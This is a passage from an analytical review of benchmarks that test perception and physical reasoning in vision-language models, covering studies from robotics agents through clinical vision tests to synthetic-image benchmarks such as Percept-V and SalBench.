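Another argument, from robotics, concerns mid-level perception more directly than MVP-Bench does. A description of a scene's surfaces and distances is useful for driving, walking and picking things up, so a system that has one needn't learn each task from raw pixels. *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) tested this idea by training agents in video games to drive through a city, ride a dirt bike along a trail and fight opponents in a maze. Some agents received only the image, while others also received maps of properties such as depth, motion and segmentation, which marks the region each object occupies.

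The agents with the extra maps did better at all three tasks, and depth and segmentation helped most. In the driving task, the two kinds of agent performed almost equally well in areas where they had trained, but the agents with maps did better in new areas, even with a tenth of the training experience. Further training didn't remove the difference, because the image-only agents tended to learn peculiarities of their training areas. The maps still helped when a small network estimated them from the image. That network had no information that the image lacked, so the benefit came from the information being in a more usable form.

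*Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (2018) reports a similar benefit for agents that used features from networks trained on 20 vision tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth and classifying objects. These agents learned notably faster than agents that started from scratch.

These agents were small networks that learned to act in a few simulated places. A vision-language model trains on far more varied images, so it may not have the same deficit. But Kamath and colleagues found that web captions rarely describe where things are, so the model may be under less pressure to learn about depth than an agent that crashes when it misjudges a distance.

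### Right answers from wrong seeing

Kanade and Ganu give a further reason to test perception separately. They took 150 diagrams from existing logic tests and added a question to each about what the picture shows, such as how many triangles it contains. They then read the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model they tested. It solved 41% of the puzzles (about 62), but 29% of those correct solutions (about 18) contained a mistake about the picture, which checking only the final answers would have missed.

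In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that these were missing. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and their reasoning described images they had not been given. Three of the benchmarks were medical. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a model could frighten them by describing a skin lesion it had never seen, and its answer would read like one based on a real photograph. Asadi and colleagues want benchmarks without the textual cues that make such guesses succeed, rather than models with a particular set of perceptual levels, but their results support the view that a correct answer should rest on correct seeing.

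*Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) applies that view to training. Its method separates perception from reasoning and has the model write an accurate caption before it reasons about the image. But an explicit description helps only if it is right. When Kanade and Ganu asked models to redraw a diagram as code before answering a question about it, accuracy generally didn't improve and often fell, because the models drew shapes in the wrong form or orientation. The game-playing agents had a separate network trained to produce depth and segmentation maps, whereas these models had to describe the picture using the same faulty perception that the description was supposed to correct.

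### Visual Room 2.0

If correct seeing matters to understanding, models should understand more when they see correctly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Visual Room 2.0*, a benchmark first released in November 2025, and reached a sceptical conclusion. The name refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who doesn't understand Chinese produces sensible replies in it by following a rulebook. In the visual version, an operator follows rules for describing every detail of a picture without knowing what the picture means.

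The benchmark uses 350 images with accompanying text from Reddit forums devoted to happiness, sadness, humour and sarcasm. Each image has six questions, three about perception and three about what the researchers call cognition. The table gives the average percentage scores of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Level | Perception tasks | Average | Cognition tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
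| Low | Colours, shapes and other attributes | 85.34 | Matching text to the image, recognising actions | 82.25 |
| Middle | Objects, written words, type of scene | 82.89 | Emotion, sarcasm, humour | 69.90 |
| High | Describing the whole scene | 69.03 | Common sense, causes, intentions, social relations | 61.15 |

The models averaged 79.09% on perception and 71.10% on cognition. The fall between middle and high perception is hard to interpret because the format changes there. Five of the six questions are multiple-choice, but for high-level perception the model writes a description, which must be at least 75% similar to a reference text. Anthropic's Claude 4 drafted the reference texts, people verified them, and Claude 4 also supplied half of each similarity score. GPT-5 scored 69.00% on these descriptions, while Qwen2.5-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 74.25%. The difference may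 reflect how closely each model's descriptions resembled the reference texts more than how much each model saw. The researchers also give no human baseline, so it is unclear how much people's scores would decline across the same levels.

The researchers then looked only at cases where a model had answered the perception questions correctly. Cognition scores barely changed, rising by 0.09 points at the low level and 1.31 at the middle level, and falling by 0.37 at the high level. Models still got 28.6% of the cognition questions wrong. *Visual Room 2.0* concludes that cognition doesn't depend causally on perception.

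*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) separates failures to extract the evidence a decision requires from failures to use it. The *Visual Room 2.0* result supports a narrower conclusion because it doesn't establish which kind of failure occurred. Its perception questions needn't concern the evidence that its cognition questions require. A model may identify the colour of a man's jacket and the objects around him, yet miss the raised eyebrow that makes a caption sarcastic. It may also recognise the sarcasm from the caption alone.

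One of the benchmark's own experiments also fits poorly with the claim of independence. When models answered the six questions in order and could refer back to their earlier answers, most did better on cognition, and some gained up to 15% at the high level. One Gemini model got worse. The improvement resembles the one in *VCU-Bridge* and suggests that models can use lower-level information when they have it, but often don't gather it unprompted.

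### Letting training find the levels

None of this shows that anyone has to design the levels. Zhou and colleagues describe, but argue against, the rival view that a system trained directly on a task will develop any perceptual abilities it needs along the way. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) shows this happening in part. A robot learned tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle through joint training of the visual and motor parts of its network. The visual part had first been trained to estimate an object's position. After joint training, it tracked more points on objects relevant to the task, including one on the bottle cap, and fewer in the background. These adapted features were not fully robust, since the robot succeeded in 88.9% of trials with the bottle in its training positions but only 62.5% with distracting objects in view.

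More recent evidence for this view comes from video generators. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 could detect edges and segment objects without explicit training for either task. *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video generator adapted to produce maps of depth, surface orientation and segmentation. The adapted model often matched or beat specialist models, and in some comparisons it reached similar results with 7 to 500 times less training data. Wang and colleagues reason that a model can't generate convincing video without learning about three-dimensional shape and learning that objects persist when hidden.

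This is good evidence that general training can produce several levels of perception. It also suggests that the training objective matters, because predicting video rewards a model for learning geometry more than matching captions does. Wang and colleagues still needed further training, mostly on computer-generated video, to turn what the generator had learned into accurate maps. A model that can produce a depth map may also not use that knowledge when asked what a scene means, which is the ability MVP-Bench was meant to test.

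The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes the objection further in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers keep trying to build in "how we think we think", and that general methods with more computation overtake these attempts. One of his examples is vision, where early systems searched for edges or described objects as generalised cylinders, much as Marr proposed, and modern networks do better without either. On this view, an account of human vision is a poor guide to designing machine vision.

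In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes Sutton's lesson, arguing that learned systems have also required a great deal of human ingenuity, which Sutton does not count. A lab at Brown University accepts in a 2026 post that Sutton has been right about computer vision, but suggests that a model may learn more per example from three-dimensional data than from flat images. Some models that generate 3D objects learned from fewer than a million examples, although the lab says its comparison needs more careful measurement. Choosing 3D data would be a way to encourage mid-level perception without specifying how the model should represent it.

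Sutton's argument applies to how people build a model and much less to how they test it. Researchers can want a model that detects a gun and uses that in its answer without wanting to copy the human visual system. The phrase "like humans" in MVP-Bench's subtitle can mean that a model works the way human vision does or that it gives the answers people would give, and the paper's experiments measure only the answers.

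A more practical alternative is to leave the missing levels to other software. Fu and colleagues saw the success of specialist programs on BLINK as a possible route to better general models, and Zhou and colleagues showed with their small map-making network that a separate component can help. This approach would suit questions about distance or matching points, for which accurate specialist programs exist. It would help less with the tennis player. A detector could identify a gun, but the language backbone would still have to interpret the gun in that scene and determine when to call the detector. Some researchers have therefore tried to build several levels of vision into the model itself.

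## Judging depth, stability and motion in physical scenes, 2023 to 2026

In MVP-Bench, a photograph's meaning changes because one object replaces another, but the outcome of a physical scene can change even when the objects stay the same. A cup that stands safely on a table will fall if someone slides it a few centimetres too far. To predict what will happen next, a viewer needs to work out the three-dimensional shape of the objects, including the hidden parts, and see which objects touch and which hold others up. The viewer also needs to know what the objects are made of, because a glass breaks where a rubber ball bounces. BLINK's depth task, which is only to judge which of two points is closer, covers a small part of this ability.

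### Will the tower fall?

In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) treated models as participants in psychology experiments. They first posted the study in November 2023, and the published version covers GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and three small open models (Fuyu, Otter and LLaMA-Adapter V2).

The first experiment used 100 photographs of towers made from two to four coloured wooden blocks. All the models named the background colour almost perfectly, and GPT-4V and Claude 3 were also good at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom. But these two were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the towers were stable, and Claude 3's margin could have been luck (p = 0.078). The other three did no better than chance. People also found the task hard, with 107 participants averaging 65.6%.

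An invented example shows why naming the blocks doesn't help much. Take a tower of n equal blocks of width w, with centres at horizontal positions x₁ (bottom) to xₙ (top). If the blocks are shifted only left or right, the tower stands when, for every block k below the top one,

| (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ) / (n − k) − xₖ | < w/2.

For a tower to stand, the centre of mass of everything above each block must lie over that block. Suppose the blocks are 10 centimetres wide, with red at the bottom, blue in the middle and yellow on top. Blue sits 3 centimetres to the right of red, and yellow 4.5 centimetres to the right of blue. The top two blocks topple because their combined centre of mass is (3 + 7.5) ÷ 2 = 5.25 centimetres to the right of red's centre, and red's edge is only 5 centimetres away. Checking each pair of neighbouring blocks separately would miss this, because blue and yellow each have more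 than half their width on the block below.

If yellow were 1 centimetre further left, the figure would be 4.75 and the tower would stand. The list "yellow, blue, red" correctly describes both towers, and in a photograph where each block is 40 pixels wide, yellow's position differs between them by 4 pixels. A model that gets the stability question wrong may have misjudged the offsets, or judged them correctly but failed to combine them. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that poor basic vision explains part of the models' weakness, since some models also failed much simpler questions.

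The researchers compared the models' answers with both the truth and people's judgements. GPT-4V was the only model whose stability judgements were related to people's, and the relationship was weak, with an R² (the share of variation the regression accounts for) of 0.066, compared with 0.354 for individual people against the group average. People got about a third of the towers wrong, so agreeing with them is different from being accurate. A program that calculated the physics exactly would be more accurate than people but might agree with them less than another person would.

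Two further experiments tested how models judge causes. In one, models saw 42 computer-generated stacks and said how many red blocks would fall if someone removed the grey one. GPT-4V and Fuyu came close to human accuracy and beat a baseline of half the number of blocks in each image. But if most removals bring down only a few blocks, a model can beat that baseline just by guessing low. In the other, models rated how responsible the grey block was for the stack's stability on a scale from 0 to 100, and Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 every time.

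The other experiment used 18 drawings of two colliding balls, with arrows for their paths, and asked whether ball B would have gone through a gate if ball A had not been there. This time GPT-4V answered 100 for every drawing. Fuyu matched people best, with an R² of 0.185, compared with 0.698 between people. Most models also had trouble saying which way the balls were moving, even though the prompt explained the arrows. The drawings are only an indirect test of seeing motion, because reading arrows is a different skill.

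### Materials, light and impossible events

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of physical understanding, with 10,002 four-option questions about images, videos or both. Most of the 75 models tested scored around 40%. The table gives percentage scores for people and the two best models.

| Domain | Examples of what the questions cover | Chance | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
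|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object properties | Mass, friction, elasticity | 25.0 | 97.10 | 56.91 | 57.26 |
| Object relationships | Position, relative motion | 25.0 | 95.67 | 64.80 | 63.61 |
| Scene | Light source, viewpoint, temperature | 25.0 | 94.91 | 30.15 | 36.52 |
| Dynamics | Collisions, throwing, fluids | 25.0 | 95.68 | 46.99 | 41.56 |
| Average | | 25.0 | 95.87 | 49.49 | 49.11 |

The weakest domain was questions about the scene as a whole, where GPT-4o scored only 5 points above guessing. These questions are the furthest from naming things, and some ask where the light comes from, which captions rarely mention. Chow and colleagues attributed most errors to faulty perception and missing physical knowledge. When they gave GPT-4o specialist vision programs and a store of physical facts to help with both, its score improved by 18.4%. These results date from January 2025, and both models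 in the table came out in 2024.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests expectations that infants develop, whereas PhysBench mixes perception with knowledge taught in school. It uses 1,416 computer-generated videos that follow or break one of four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another.

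Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should hit a brick obstacle and change course if the obstacle is in the way, and carry straight on if it isn't. The impossible videos swap these outcomes. Each movement therefore appears in one possible and one impossible video, so a model has to relate the movement to the obstacle and can't succeed by learning that one movement looks odd. The obstacle is often out of view at the critical moment.

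People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, by majority vote among three viewers. Guessing gives 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best vision-language model in the study, scored 55.6%. That was its best result over many runs with different settings, so its typical score was probably lower. V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, scored 53.8%, though it had scored 98.3% on the original, visually simpler IntPhys test. Its near-perfect score on the older test evidently didn't mean that it had learned principles it could apply in realistic scenes.

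Results from 2026 are only a little better, although they come from video models rather than vision-language models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, on the models' internal representations to separate possible from impossible videos. Accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026), a probe on V-JEPA 2 reached about 58% on this question, while the same model's representations gave about 98% on a four-way question about a video's appearance.

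Vision-language models have improved quickly on VPCT, a test in which they predict which bucket a ball will land in. According to *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026), the best score rose from below 50% in April 2025 to 91% within a year. When the researchers turned the buckets upside down, so that they couldn't catch anything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 96% to 4%. Yet the model was right every time it was asked whether the buckets were upside down. The researchers conclude that the models use a shortcut and don't understand the physics.

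That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because asking which bucket a ball will land in implies that it will land in one, and a model may answer accordingly. Even so, Gemini could report the crucial fact but didn't use it to predict the outcome, much as GPT-4V could list a tower's blocks but couldn't tell whether they would fall.

### One object from two sides

*Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced MOCHI, a benchmark that tests whether people and image models can use an object's shape to recognise it from an unfamiliar angle. The task is typically to find the odd one out among three images, two showing the same object from different viewpoints and one showing a different object. The objects include familiar ones, such as chairs, and abstract shapes with no name, for which verbal knowledge is little help. The benchmark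 has more than 2,000 sets of images, and over 500 people completed 35,000 trials.

MOCHI tests vision encoders directly, without a language backbone. The researchers trained a small classifier on each encoder's output to decide whether two images showed the same object, then used it to pick the odd one out. They rescaled accuracy so that 0% means chance and 100% means perfect. On this scale, people scored 78% and the best encoder, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44%. With three images to choose from, that means about 85% and 63% of answers were correct. CLIP encoders averaged 29% on the same scale. Accuracy rose slowly with model size; the largest DINOv2 had thirteen times as many parameters as the base version and scored 12 points higher.

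Time explains some of the human advantage. Bonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who saw the images for less than a tenth of a second did about as well as vision models. With more time, people did better than the models, partly because they could move their eyes between the relevant parts. In MOCHI, people also took longer on harder trials, whereas an encoder processes each image once, whatever the difficulty.

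At least one vision model no longer shows the encoders' deficit on MOCHI. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that VGGT, a model trained on many views of the same scenes, scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. VGGT is not a vision-language model.

### A room from a video

Someone who walks through a flat can usually say afterwards where the sofa was in relation to the door, even if the two were never in view together. VSI-Bench, introduced in *Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tests whether models can do this from video. It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real interiors, with most of the answers taken from existing 3D scans of the rooms. The questions cover layout (such as the direction of one object from another), the order in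 which objects appear, and size and distance.

Nobody can estimate a distance exactly, so numerical answers earn partial credit. If y is the true value and ŷ the estimate, the score is

(1/10) Σ_θ 1[ |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ ], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 3 metres for a true distance of 4 has a relative error of 0.25. It passes the five most lenient thresholds and fails the other five, so it scores 50%.

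People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model. They scored between 94% and 100% on layout and order. The gap was much smaller for measurements, perhaps because a model trained on text about furniture can give a plausible height for a stool without estimating it from the video. Seven of the twelve open models scored below a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question.

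The researchers asked Gemini to explain 163 of its incorrect answers, and attributed about 71% of the errors to spatial reasoning and few to failures to recognise objects. This evidence is limited because a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. In a more informative experiment, they had Gemini mark the objects' positions on a 10 × 10 grid. It got the distance between neighbouring objects right 64% of the time but did much worse for objects further apart. Making this map first raised its accuracy on questions about relative distance from 46% to 56%. When the researchers supplied the correct map, accuracy rose to 66%, or 78% with a finer grid.

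Gemini's poor map was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model still got at least a fifth of the questions wrong when given the correct layout. Telling it to think step by step in words lowered its average score on the benchmark by about 4%.

### Spatial questions that need no picture

Some spatial questions are easy to answer without seeing anything. Leonard, Woodard and Murray (2025), in *Why Multimodal Models Struggle with Spatial Reasoning*, report that a text-only GPT-4 did surprisingly well on OpenEQA, a test of spatial understanding in real scenes, and that GPT-4V did only slightly better. If someone asks what is above a kitchen sink, "a tap" or "a window" is usually a good guess. Because a model's score on such a test includes answers it could have guessed, the useful figure is how much the images improve that score.

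A small improvement could mean that the questions are too easy to guess or that the model makes poor use of the images. *SSMNBench* (2026), which asks about people and objects photographed from several directions, helps distinguish these explanations. Without images, a model scored about 25%, the same as guessing, so the text of the questions reveals little about the answers. With images, people scored about 93% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 44%. On questions that require more than one view, removing a necessary view lowered people's scores from 93.0% to 61.8%, but Gemini's only from 44.0% to 41.9%, so Gemini had apparently gained almost nothing from that view.

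A test by Leonard and colleagues shows how a verbal rule can imitate a spatial ability. They showed GPT-4o pictures of a figure and a cube, with the figure turned to eight angles. The model's answers were always correct when it was asked whether the cube was in front of the figure or behind it. When asked whether the cube was to the figure's left or right, it began to fail when the figure's viewpoint differed from the camera's by about 90 degrees. The researchers then prompted it to work in steps and to swap left and right if the figure faced the camera. This largely fixed its answers for figures facing the camera directly, but not for those at angles in between. If the test had included only figures facing towards or away from the camera, GPT-4o would have seemed able to take another person's perspective.

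*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning from images improves what models know, using 1,400 questions about the senses with no images. One was whether a person's elbows are higher or lower than their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. Four vision-language models beat the text-only models they were built from by an average of 2.3 points. The largest pair scored 63.9% and 62.3%, and people scored 86%. The test doesn't measure how well the models see, but it suggests that their spatial knowledge comes largely from text, which makes it harder to tell from a correct answer whether a model used an image it was given.

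### Answers in pictures

Written multiple-choice options can also give away the answer. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a video benchmark whose options are frames instead of text. In the first of three tasks, the model receives a clip of someone at home and chooses the frames that come just before or after a given action. The wrong options are the right frames in reverse order, a shuffled selection, and frames from the wrong side of the action. The second task shows the start of a simulated video of stacked blocks and asks for the frames that follow. The third removes the moment of contact from a clip, such as a shoe leaving a foot, and tests whether the model responds as if it had seen that moment.

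The table gives percentage scores for three of the ten models and for ten people who answered a sample of the questions. Chakraborty and colleagues include the human scores only to show that the tasks are possible and warn against comparing them directly with the models' scores.

| Task | Chance | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames before or after an action | 25.0 | 44.0 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
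| What the blocks do next | 25.0 | 80.0 | 69.6 | 28.4 | 41.8 |
| Whether a moment of contact was shown | 50.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |

Gemini's score on the first task rose from 30.0% to 73.9% when the options were written descriptions. The researchers take this as evidence that written options can inflate scores. But the two versions don't test quite the same thing. Some of the written distractors described actions from other videos, whereas the visual ones included the correct frames played backwards, which are much harder to rule out. Harder written options lowered Gemini's score only to 71.5%, but choosing the right description still doesn't require a model to tell forwards from backwards. People found the visual version hard too. And some of Gemini's errors weren't failures to see, because it identified the right option in its written reasoning and then gave the letter of another.

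The block task is the closest of the three to predicting a fall, and Gemini did fairly well on it. However, the wrong options are all reversed or shuffled frames, and none shows the blocks falling differently. A model can therefore find the answer by choosing the frames that continue smoothly from the ones it was given, without judging whether the stack is stable.

The same task also shows that verbal descriptions lose useful visual information. When the researchers replaced the frames showing the visual options with GPT-5.4's descriptions of them, Gemini's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.1%.

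## Tests borrowed from clinics and psychology, 2025

A wrong answer about whether a tower will fall doesn't show where a model went wrong, and clinicians face a similar problem with patients. After a stroke, someone who can't name a picture of a comb may no longer see the lines clearly, may be unable to group them into a shape, or may see the shape without knowing what it is. Clinical vision tests help tell these possibilities apart.

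*Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, a study of 64 patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in recognising objects, reports separate tests for each stage of vision. The low-level tests covered sharpness of sight, contrast and colour, and the Leuven Perceptual Organisation Screening Test (L-POST) covered the intermediate stage. Other tests covered the recognition of words, objects and faces. A patient who fails only the recognition tests probably doesn't have a problem with basic eyesight.

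A single test can miss a recognition problem. *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences in an individual* describes LG, a young man who had had trouble recognising objects since childhood. He correctly named 45 of 54 pictures on one test, which is in the normal range. But he scored only 12.5 out of 30 on the Hooper test, which shows an object cut into scattered pieces, and he had difficulty with overlapping drawings.

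Many clinical tests come with norms, which record how healthy adults score and how much their scores vary. In 2024, researchers gave chatbots one such test, the MoCA, which screens for cognitive decline. According to BMJ Group, GPT-4o scored 26 out of 30 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All the chatbots did poorly on tasks such as drawing a clock, but that task tests planning and drawing as well as sight.

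### Fifty-one tests for three models

In April 2025, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland released a study of vision in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were among the best commercial models when the pair tested them in late 2024. Of the 51 tests, 29 came from clinical batteries, including L-POST, the Hooper test and the Birmingham Object Recognition Battery (BORB). The other 22 used MindSet: Vision, a collection of images based on well-established findings in experimental psychology.

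The models had to name what they saw, choose the best match for a target, decide whether two things were the same, or answer a yes/no question. The researchers asked each question separately, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Most of the images could not have appeared in training data, because the researchers generated them or scanned them from test materials that weren't available online.

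For 24 tests, the researchers used published scores from healthy adults. For the other 27, they recruited 60 people online. They then applied the usual clinical criterion. If healthy people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, a score x counts as a clinically significant impairment when

(x − μ) / σ < −2.

Of the 50 tests with an available standard deviation, GPT-4o and Claude each met this criterion on 18 and Gemini on 16. GPT-4o and Claude each exceeded the human average by the same margin on one test, and Gemini did so on two. The models' average accuracy over all the tests was 69.5%, far above chance. They also tended to fail the same tests, with correlations above 0.79 between every pair of models.

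On average, the models slightly outperformed people on high-level tests, such as naming objects from outlines or silhouettes. They did much worse than people on low- and mid-level tests, and the difference between those two levels was not statistically significant. They had particular trouble with overlapping and partly hidden shapes. Storrs suggests in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) that training data may explain this, because many captions name objects but few give the exact size, shape and position of lines. Kamath and colleagues' search of web captions for spatial language produced results consistent with this explanation.

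The models' advantage at recognition may not be entirely visual, because people can recognise an object but fail to recall its name, and they get tired or distracted during a long test.

The low- and mid-level results also need careful interpretation. Most naming tasks were in the high-level group, so the question format may account for some of the difference between levels. Each L-POST test had only five questions, so one mistake lowers the score by 20 percentage points. Five of the MindSet tests gave full marks for choosing as people do. In one, the model was given a shape and two altered versions, and had to say which version looked more like the original. A model can choose differently from people on this test without having misperceived anything.

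### Two lines and three letters

BORB's length test measures low-level perception. In each of 30 trials, the test-taker sees two horizontal lines and says whether they are the same length. Tangtartharakul and Storrs drew each line in a separate image 512 pixels wide. The caption "a black horizontal line" would fit a 200-pixel line and a 190-pixel line equally well.

*First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, a study of people with a rare condition that affects the face, reports scores that illustrate the clinical criterion. Eight healthy people in one comparison group averaged 27.50 out of 30 on this test, with a standard deviation of 1.60. The cut-off is two standard deviations below that average, or 24.3. One participant with the condition scored 22, which is 3.4 standard deviations below the average. A model with 24 correct answers would also count as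 impaired, although its accuracy would be 80% and guessing gives 50%.

In another BORB test, the task is to judge whether the gaps in two circles are in the same place. The same eight people averaged 33.63 out of 40, but with a standard deviation of 5.10, which puts the cut-off at 23.4. A model could get just 60% right without being counted as impaired, so the number of impairments in the Auckland study depends partly on how much healthy people vary.

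BORB's overlapping letters task tests mid-level perception. The researchers placed three capital letters, such as E, J and A, on top of one another and asked the model to name them. The viewer has to work out which strokes belong together where lines cross, as when the crossbar of the A runs into an arm of the E. The model earns a point only if it names all three letters. If it read each letter correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get about 73% of the triplets right (0.9³).

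The same three letters also appeared side by side, with the same scoring rule. The models matched people on this version, so they clearly knew the alphabet and understood the task, but they did considerably worse when the letters overlapped. This comparison is better evidence of a mid-level weakness than the averages for each level, because the letters and the type of answer stayed the same.

### Why MVP-Bench found the opposite order

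The Auckland result seems to contradict MVP-Bench, where GPT-4o did better at the low level than at the high level. The results differ mainly because the two studies use "low-level" for different abilities. A difference between models can't explain the reversal, since both studies tested GPT-4o.

| Ability | Level in the Auckland study | Level in MVP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing lengths, sizes or orientations | Low | Low, where it appears |
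| Separating overlapping or partly hidden shapes | Mid | No separate level |
| Recognising an object, such as a gun | High | Low |
| Inferring a person's role or behaviour | Not tested | High |

Object recognition is the highest level on the Auckland scale and the lowest on MVP-Bench's, and the models did best at it in both studies. They did worse at comparing simple properties, organising them into shapes, and inferring what a scene meant. The two results are compatible and suggest that the models of 2024 were strongest in the middle of the range, where an image is easiest to put into words.

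GPT-4o scored about 10 points below people on MVP-Bench's low-level questions, whereas the models in the Auckland tests matched people at naming objects. The images may explain the difference. The Auckland tests mostly showed one object on a plain background, while MVP-Bench used whole scenes, half of them edited so that an object might conflict with its surroundings.

### Images made by a program

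Clinical tests are short, and someone has to draw or scan each item. Two other 2025 benchmarks borrowed categories from tests of visual perception but used programs to generate the images and correct answers, so researchers can produce any number of new items and control their difficulty.

*Do You See Me*, by Kanade and Ganu, has 2,612 questions about 1,758 images. Its seven tasks include counting overlapping shapes, reading letters that barely stand out from their background, and spotting which group of shapes matches a target when the others have been slightly rotated or resized. Seven people averaged 96.49%, while the best of eight models averaged about 50%.

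That gap depends on how difficult the researchers made the questions. They set the range of difficulty by finding where GPT-4o began to fail often, so the score doesn't measure how often models misread ordinary pictures. But people did cope with the added difficulty much better than the models. When matching groups of shapes, the commercial models were 12 points behind people on items that people rated easy and 45 points behind on items they rated hard.

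On Kanade and Ganu's separate set of logic puzzles, only 54.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses with correct answers were free of errors. Of the responses with correct answers, 29% contained a mistake about the picture, and others contained mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic.

*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) introduced 30 simple tasks with 200 images each. The images contain circles, lines, grids and other plain shapes. Every task has 20 levels of difficulty, usually set by the number of objects. A later version of the paper adds newer models. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tasks for GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters.

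| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting circles | 57.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Comparing sizes | 36.5 | 27.0 | 81.0 |
| Matching outlines | 23.0 | 66.0 | 82.0 |
| Sorting lines | 22.0 | 26.5 | 40.5 |
| Mirror images | 12.5 | 33.5 | 32.5 |
| Layered shapes | 11.5 | 24.0 | 16.5 |
| Identifying the colours present | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| All 30 tasks | 31.65 | 55.22 | 66.92 |

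Gemma 4 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4o overall and made no mistakes at counting circles, but it improved much less on layered shapes and mirror images. Sixteen students who answered a sample of the questions scored more than 26 points above the best model. About 8% of Gemma 4's answers broke the required format, but counting them all as correct would raise its score to only about 75%.

The gap between people and models was widest on the colour task, where people scored 90% on a sample of questions and the best model scored 6.67% on the same ones. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models confuse similar colours, such as turquoise and blue, even though the image includes a legend.

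Accuracy fell steadily as the number of objects grew. Some of this would happen even if a model saw every object equally well, because many tasks require a complete list. A model that identifies each object correctly 95% of the time would get a list of five right 77% of the time, but a list of twenty only 36%. People's errors add up in the same way, yet they still do well. Low resolution isn't the explanation either. Doubling the image size raised GPT-5 mini's average across the seven skills only from 54.77% to 55.62%. Halving it lowered the average to 41.16%, so the model was using the images.

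Larger, stronger models of the time also had trouble with related tasks. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on comparing two images, following a continuous contour, and jumping between distant parts of a picture to find a series of targets. The models barely beat guessing on two versions of these tasks that people find trivial, even though some had done well on earlier tests of simple shapes.

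Both teams tested whether more training could close the gap, using new examples of their own tasks and the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. Kanade and Ganu used about 67,000 examples and raised the model's score on their tasks from 40.91% to 51.75%. Ghosh and colleagues used 60,000 and raised its score on theirs from 18.10% to as much as 84.30%, which shows that a model of this design can learn such tasks. But the model with the highest score improved by less than 4 points on CV-Bench, a test with real photographs, and not at all on a test of colour perception. It had apparently learned Percept-V's tasks without becoming much better at seeing in general.

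### The odd one out

A person looking at a grid of small circles with one large circle among them notices the large one immediately. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, used images of this kind to build a benchmark called SalBench. The model has to choose from a list of features to say how one object differs from the rest. The benchmark contains 2,514 computer-generated grids, where the difference is in colour, size or orientation, and 2,001 photographs, where it may also be in shape, pattern, focus or location.

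More than one feature can be correct, so the main results use an F1 score. For a single feature, such as colour, this is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the images for which the model names the feature correctly, FP those for which it names it wrongly, and FN those for which it leaves it out. If colour is a correct answer for 60 images, and a model names it for 50 and is right about 40 of them, its F1 score is 80 ÷ (80 + 10 + 20), or about 73%. The benchmark then averages over the features.

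GPT-4o scored 89.2% on the grids and 47.6% on the photographs. The paper's abstract gives the 47.6% as accuracy and presents it as evidence that models miss what is obvious to people. However, noticing the odd object is easier than listing every way it differs. Most people would immediately spot a striped umbrella among plain ones, but they might disagree about whether it differs in pattern, colour or both.

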